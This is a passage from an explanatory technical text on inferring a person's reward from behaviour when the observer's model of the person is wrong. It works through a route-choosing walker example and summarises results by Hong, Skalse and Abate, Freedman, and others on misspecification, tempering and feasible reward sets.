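Suppose a walker has w = 0.5 and β = 1, but on 40% of days takes the quiet route to see a friend who lives on it. On the other days the walker takes it 38% of the time, so the overall figure is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.38 = 63%. If an observer who doesn't know about the friend compares w = 0.5, which predicts 38%, with w = 2, which predicts 73%, the wrong value, w = 2, fits better.

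Each quiet day multiplies the odds on w = 2 by 1.94, and each busy day divides them by 2.31. After 10 typical days the odds are 2.7 to 1, and after 100 they are about 20,000 to 1. About 7% of 100-day records would still favour w = 0.5 by chance, but after 1,000 days fewer than one record in 100,000 would.

The growth rate has a simple formula. On average, each day adds

KL(actual behaviour ‖ prediction if w = 0.5) − KL(actual behaviour ‖ prediction if w = 2)

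to the log odds, which here is 0.127 − 0.026 = 0.101. A standard theorem in statistics generalises this. As independent observations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the candidate whose predictions are closest to the actual behaviour in KL divergence, provided that the prior doesn't rule it out and no other candidate is equally close. If the model is right, the true value has a divergence of zero and wins. If the model is wrong, the posterior narrows just as fast around whichever candidate is closest. Its width then measures how sure the observer should be about which candidate fits best, and gives no indication of how far that candidate is from the truth.

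If w can take any value, the best-fitting value is 1.52, which predicts exactly 63%. After 100 days the standard error is 0.21, so the true value is almost five standard errors away. A guide who used this estimate would insist on the quiet route on ordinary days too, and the walker would lose 0.5 each time.

### Giving each observation less weight

One partial remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

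p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ)^η × p(θ).

This is a tempered likelihood. With η = 0.1, 100 days of data count as ten, and the odds on w = 2 are 2.7 to 1 instead of 20,000 to 1. If w can take any value and the prior is flat, the estimate stays at 1.52 but its standard error rises to 0.65, so the true value is only 1.6 standard errors away.

Unlike tempering, lowering β changes what each candidate predicts. With β = 0.1, the observer would need w = 6.2 to explain the same 63%.

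Tempering can't change the direction of the evidence, so after 1,000 days the odds are back to about 20,000 to 1. To prevent this, η would have to shrink in proportion to the number of days, and the observer would then stop learning. Even when the model is right, tempering means the observer needs ten times as many walks to reach the same confidence. Tempering makes most sense when the observations partly repeat each other, like the 66 comparisons that Brown and colleagues formed from 12 trajectories. The observer has then counted some evidence more than once, and a well-chosen η roughly corrects for this.

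### When a small error can ruin the estimate

Visits to the friend on 40% of days make the model badly wrong. If the walker visits on only 4% of days, the estimate of w is 0.60, and its error falls from 1.02 to 0.10. It would be reassuring if a smaller error in the model always led to a smaller error in the estimate, because no model of a person is exactly right.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. The paper's counterexample works for any record of continuous actions and any assumed model. Suppose a walker who can rest anywhere along a path stops at 3.2 km, and the observer infers that their favourite spot is nearby. Their favourite spot is actually at 9 km, but for people with that favourite, the probability density of stopping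 has a spike one millimetre wide exactly where this walker stopped. The density is highest there, so the recorded stop is the "most likely" action. But the spike is so narrow that the total probability of stopping within it is tiny, and the observer's model, which leaves it out, is almost exactly right about how such people behave.

By making the interval narrower, Hong and colleagues can bring the model as close to the truth as they like, in every state and for every reward. The error in the estimate can still be at least half the largest distance between any two candidates. (They state a higher figure, which fails if the estimate is in the middle of the range.)

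They point out that the person's quirk has to match the recorded actions exactly, while stopping a centimetre away remains unlikely. More data would also expose the error, since this walker would stop near 9 km on nearly every other day.

### When a small error stays small

For less contrived people, Hong and colleagues prove a reassuring bound. Let θ\* be the true weights and θ̃ the weights that best fit the data under the observer's model. The policy divergence is the KL divergence between the person's actual action probabilities and those the model predicts for θ\*, averaged over the states the person visits. Then

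expected ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × policy divergence.

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. For every state and action, the log-probability of the action, as a function of θ, must curve downwards by at least c in every direction.

The proof for unlimited data has two steps. Let L(θ) be the average of −log p(a | s, θ) over the person's actual behaviour, so θ̃ minimizes L.

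1. Since L curves upwards by at least c, L(θ\*) − L(θ̃) is at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖².
2. L(θ) is the entropy of the person's behaviour plus the divergence between that behaviour and the model's prediction at θ. The entropy cancels from L(θ\*) − L(θ̃), which is therefore at most the divergence at θ\*.

This argument needs the condition only for the observer's model. Hong and colleagues also impose it on the person's true policy. (Their longer proof has a gap, because it treats as a KL divergence an average that can be negative.)

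For the walker with the friend, the policy divergence is 0.127. If w is between 0 and 2, c is 0.197 and the squared error can be at most 1.29. The actual squared error is 1.03, so the bound is quite tight. If w could be anything up to 10, c would be only 0.00012, because a walker with w near 10 almost always takes the quiet route and a small change in w barely affects the probabilities. The bound would then be about 2,000, which is useless because the squared error can't exceed 100 anyway. Small model errors are therefore guaranteed to be harmless only when the choices are informative about the weights.

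The condition can also fail outright. In Hong and colleagues' example of a 3 × 3 grid, moving up is the best action if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of moving up falls and then rises as the reward increases, so its logarithm can't curve downwards throughout.

They also bound the policy divergence for two particular errors. If the person has false beliefs about transitions, it is at most

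2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)²

times the largest error in the transition probabilities, summed over next states. For a person with the wrong discount factor there is a similar bound, proportional to the difference between the two factors. Both are proportional to the size of the mistake, but the constants are enormous. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and γ = 0.98, as in their grid experiment, the multiplier above is 75,000.

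The experiments were more encouraging than these constants. Small policy divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward in all three simulated grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. In the grids, an agent could reach a distant goal with an unknown reward or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. It slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time and could get trapped in lava. The simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too steeply. In Lunar Lander, the unknown was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated players either misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly.

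Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, treated that policy as the true behaviour, and gradually changed the observer's model from a near-optimal player to the imitation policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved. This evidence is limited because the observer's model moved straight towards the policy that generated the data, and real improvements in psychological models may be less direct. Every test also had only one unknown number, so an error in one weight couldn't mask an error in another.

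### Judging a reward by how it ranks policies

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the inferred reward leads to the right decisions, regardless of how far its weights are from the true ones. They assume unlimited data and let the reward be any function of the state, the action and the next state.

An observer who uses the Boltzmann model will infer a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best ones most often, even if their choices don't follow the exponential formula. For example, if the walker with w = 0.5 visits the friend on fewer than about 20% of days, the busy route is still the more common choice, and the observer correctly infers that it is better. With visits on 10% of days, the estimate of w is 0.76. This leads to the right choice between the original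 routes, but the wrong one if the quiet route is only 0.6 km longer.

Getting the whole ranking of policies right is harder. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model guarantees this under only one kind of error, a wrong value of β. An observer who assumes β = 2 when it is really 1 will halve every weight, which leaves every ranking unchanged. This holds only if the scale of the reward is free. If the observer has fixed the weight on length at −1, the same mistake changes the estimate of w from 2 to 1.5 on the original routes, which can change the ranking of other routes.

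An exact ranking is a strict standard, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how wrong the ranking is. They use one of the STARC metrics, a family of distances between reward functions, and calculate it in three steps.

1. Potential shaping and redistribution over next states change a reward without changing how it ranks policies. Among all the versions of each reward that they can produce, choose the one with the smallest norm.
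2. Divide it by its norm, so that scale doesn't matter. (A reward of zero stays at zero.)
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If one reward gives all policies the same value and the other doesn't, the distance is 0.5.

Suppose a walker chooses every day between the busy route, the quiet route and the noisy 4 km detour. The rewards are −2.5, −3 and −4.5 if w = 0.5, and −4, −3 and −6 if w = 2. Because the same decision repeats, the first step just subtracts the average. The second step gives (0.57, 0.23, −0.79) and (0.15, 0.62, −0.77). After halving, the distance between them is 0.28. The busy route is best if w = 0.5 and the quiet route is best if w = 2, but the detour is much worse than both in either case. Without the detour, the order of the other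 two routes would be reversed between the two rewards, and the distance would be 1.

Suppose someone uses one reward to choose between policies when the other is the true one. The worst possible loss, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance between the two rewards.

### Why a tiny error in the discount factor matters

Skalse and Abate prove that if actions affect what happens next, any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a bound below 0.5 on how far the inferred reward is from the true one by this measure. The same is true of any error in the transition probabilities. Both results apply to the Boltzmann model, maximum causal entropy and perfect rationality.

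Suppose a walker can go straight home, with a reward of 0, or stop at a café on the way. Stopping has a reward of x, and the walk home afterwards has a reward of y one step later, so stopping is worth x + γy. The walker enjoys the café and doesn't mind the walk, so x = 1 and y = 0. Their discount factor γ is 0.9, but the observer assumes it is 0.89. With β = 1, the walker stops 73% of the time, and the observer correctly infers that stopping is worth 1, but many combinations of x and y give that value.

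| x | y | Value of stopping if γ = 0.89 | Value of stopping if γ = 0.9 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9.9 | −10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 90 | −100 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 179 | −200 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The last column uses the walker's real discount factor. An observer who settled on the bottom row would conclude that someone with this walker's discount factor should avoid the café.

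The figure of 0.5 arises because two rewards can lead to identical behaviour at the person's real discount factor but have opposite rankings at the observer's. These rewards are 1 apart, and the observer can't tell which one produced the behaviour, so any reward the observer infers must be at least 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, though two rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

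Errors about transitions work the same way, by shifting probability among the possible next states. In the earlier example of the rainy trips to the park, two rewards fitted the same behaviour, but their averages had opposite signs once the chance of arriving rose from 50% to 51%.

Skalse and Abate also show that small changes in behaviour can correspond to the largest possible distance. With β = 1, walkers with w = 0.99 and w = 1.01 take the quiet route 49.75% and 50.25% of the time, but rank the two routes in opposite orders. Choosing a route for one walker using the other's w would reduce that walker's reward by only 0.01 per walk. The distance is large because it measures this loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is also 0.01.

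### How both results can be true

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people lead to more accurate inferred rewards, while Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions and measure different things.

The most important difference is which rewards are considered possible. In the café example, x and y can change together along a line without affecting the predicted behaviour. The log-likelihood has no curvature along that line, so c is zero and the bound from Hong and colleagues doesn't apply. They also assume that only one set of weights fits best. If the observer knows that y is 0, the wrong discount factor does no harm. Skalse and Abate likewise note that their negative results may not hold for a restricted set of rewards, though the true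 reward has to be in that set.

A worst-case guarantee must also cover rewards that most priors make very improbable, such as a y of −100 or below in the café example. Skalse and Abate suggest a probabilistic version of their analysis for this situation. If the true reward is very probably in a set where the model is robust, and the algorithm tends to select rewards in that set, the inferred reward is very probably close to the true one. Hong and colleagues instead bound the expected error for one true reward, and weight a mismatch in each state by how often the person visits that state.

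An error can also be large when measured by distance between weights but small when measured by distance between rankings, or vice versa. Doubling every weight is a large error by Hong and colleagues' measure but no error by Skalse and Abate's, because the ranking stays the same. The walkers with w = 0.99 and w = 1.01 are close in weight but far apart in ranking. Skalse and Abate criticise the use of distance between weights for this reason, and also object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds. Skalse and Abate's own standard is demanding, and they acknowledge that a weaker definition of regret might allow more positive results.

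The more reassuring theorem applies to the walker, whose reward has one unknown weight and whose discount factor is known. If the reward instead has a separate unknown value for every transition, an observer needs a prior or a restriction on the rewards to have any assurance about the inferred reward.

### Options the person never had

The observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Suppose a walker with w = 2 takes the busy route because they don't know the quiet one exists, so their choice is no evidence about w. An observer who thinks the walker rejected the quiet route will lower the probability of w = 2 from 0.50 to 0.30 after one walk, and after ten walks will consider w = 0.5 about 4,400 times as probable as w = 2.

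Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet after overlooking a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

The experiments tested five kinds of error about which paths a person could choose from, using simulated grids containing lava and a goal. In each trial, a simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own set of options, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. Regret is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the right set, so it is negative when the error helped.

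| Was the best path open to the person? | Robot's assumed set of options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some real options missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Some false options added | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some added | −0.001 |
| No | Some false options added | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing and some added | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the robot usually ended up with an equally good plan. The average in the last row is high because a few trials went very badly, the worst with a regret of 24.7. With 24 trials, that average has a standard error of about 1.3, so it is only a rough estimate.

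The severe failures happened when the person's path was the worst one in the set of paths the robot assumed were available. In one case the person had only two paths, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative the robot considered was shorter and crossed less lava, so it inferred that the person preferred longer paths and more lava. This can't happen if the robot's set includes all the person's real options and there are at least two, because the set will then contain a path worse than the one the person chose.

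The figures in the first two rows are opposite because swapping the person's set of options with the robot's turns a missing option into a false one and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely and the person would choose the same thing from either set, though a particular error can still do harm. The simulated people never made mistakes, but the robot used the Boltzmann model, so its model was slightly wrong even when it had the right set of options.

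Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options when in doubt. This protects against the worst failures, but it would not help with the walker who has never heard of the quiet route, because the observer already assumes too many options. If the person does something outside the assumed set, the error is at least obvious, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe default.

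### Limiting mistakes without modelling them

Another response is to stop specifying how likely each mistake is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (May 2026) assumes only that each demonstrator's average reward falls short of the best possible by no more than a declared amount ε. Its "feasible reward set" contains every reward that satisfies this condition for all demonstrators.

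The walker who visits a friend on 40% of days takes the quiet route 63% of the time. If w = 0.5, this loses an average of 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.31 per day. With a declared limit of 0.35 on the average daily loss, the feasible values of w run from 0.44 to 1.94. This range includes the true value, and watching the walker for more days doesn't change it. Adding a second walker with the same w, no friend on the quiet route, and a limit of 0.2 narrows the range to between 0.47 and 1.32.

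In exchange, the observer has to know the limits. If the declared limit for the first walker were 0.30, slightly below the real loss of 0.31, the feasible range would start at 0.52 and exclude the true value. More data would not correct this. Setting the limit to zero means assuming perfect rationality, which brings back all the problems of that assumption. The limits also depend on the scale of the reward, which the method fixes by requiring the rewards for all states and actions to be non-negative and add up to one.

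If the limits are valid, adding demonstrators can only shrink the set and never removes the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves two bounds on how wrong the remaining rewards can be. One is small when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a low limit. The other allows every demonstrator to be far from optimal, but for each seriously wrong reward it requires a demonstrator whose behaviour counts against that reward and whose limit is close to their actual loss. A generous limit therefore keeps the true reward in the set but may also leave many wrong ones there.

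The method did well in a simulated grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The error was how much less of the inferred reward the truly optimal policy earned than the policy that maximised that reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while a maximum entropy method's error fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The maximum entropy method treats frequent behaviour as desirable, and most demonstrators ignored most of the portals.

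A second test used a small language model and five demonstrators, each able to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores were higher for a correct answer than for a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. Scoring every answer equally would give 50%.

In both tests the demonstrators had complementary faults, so together they covered the whole task. If every demonstrator makes the same mistake, adding another demonstrator helps little. When nobody knows the limits, the paper recommends starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data. That is practical for a task with a measurable score, but a person's private preferences may not provide one.
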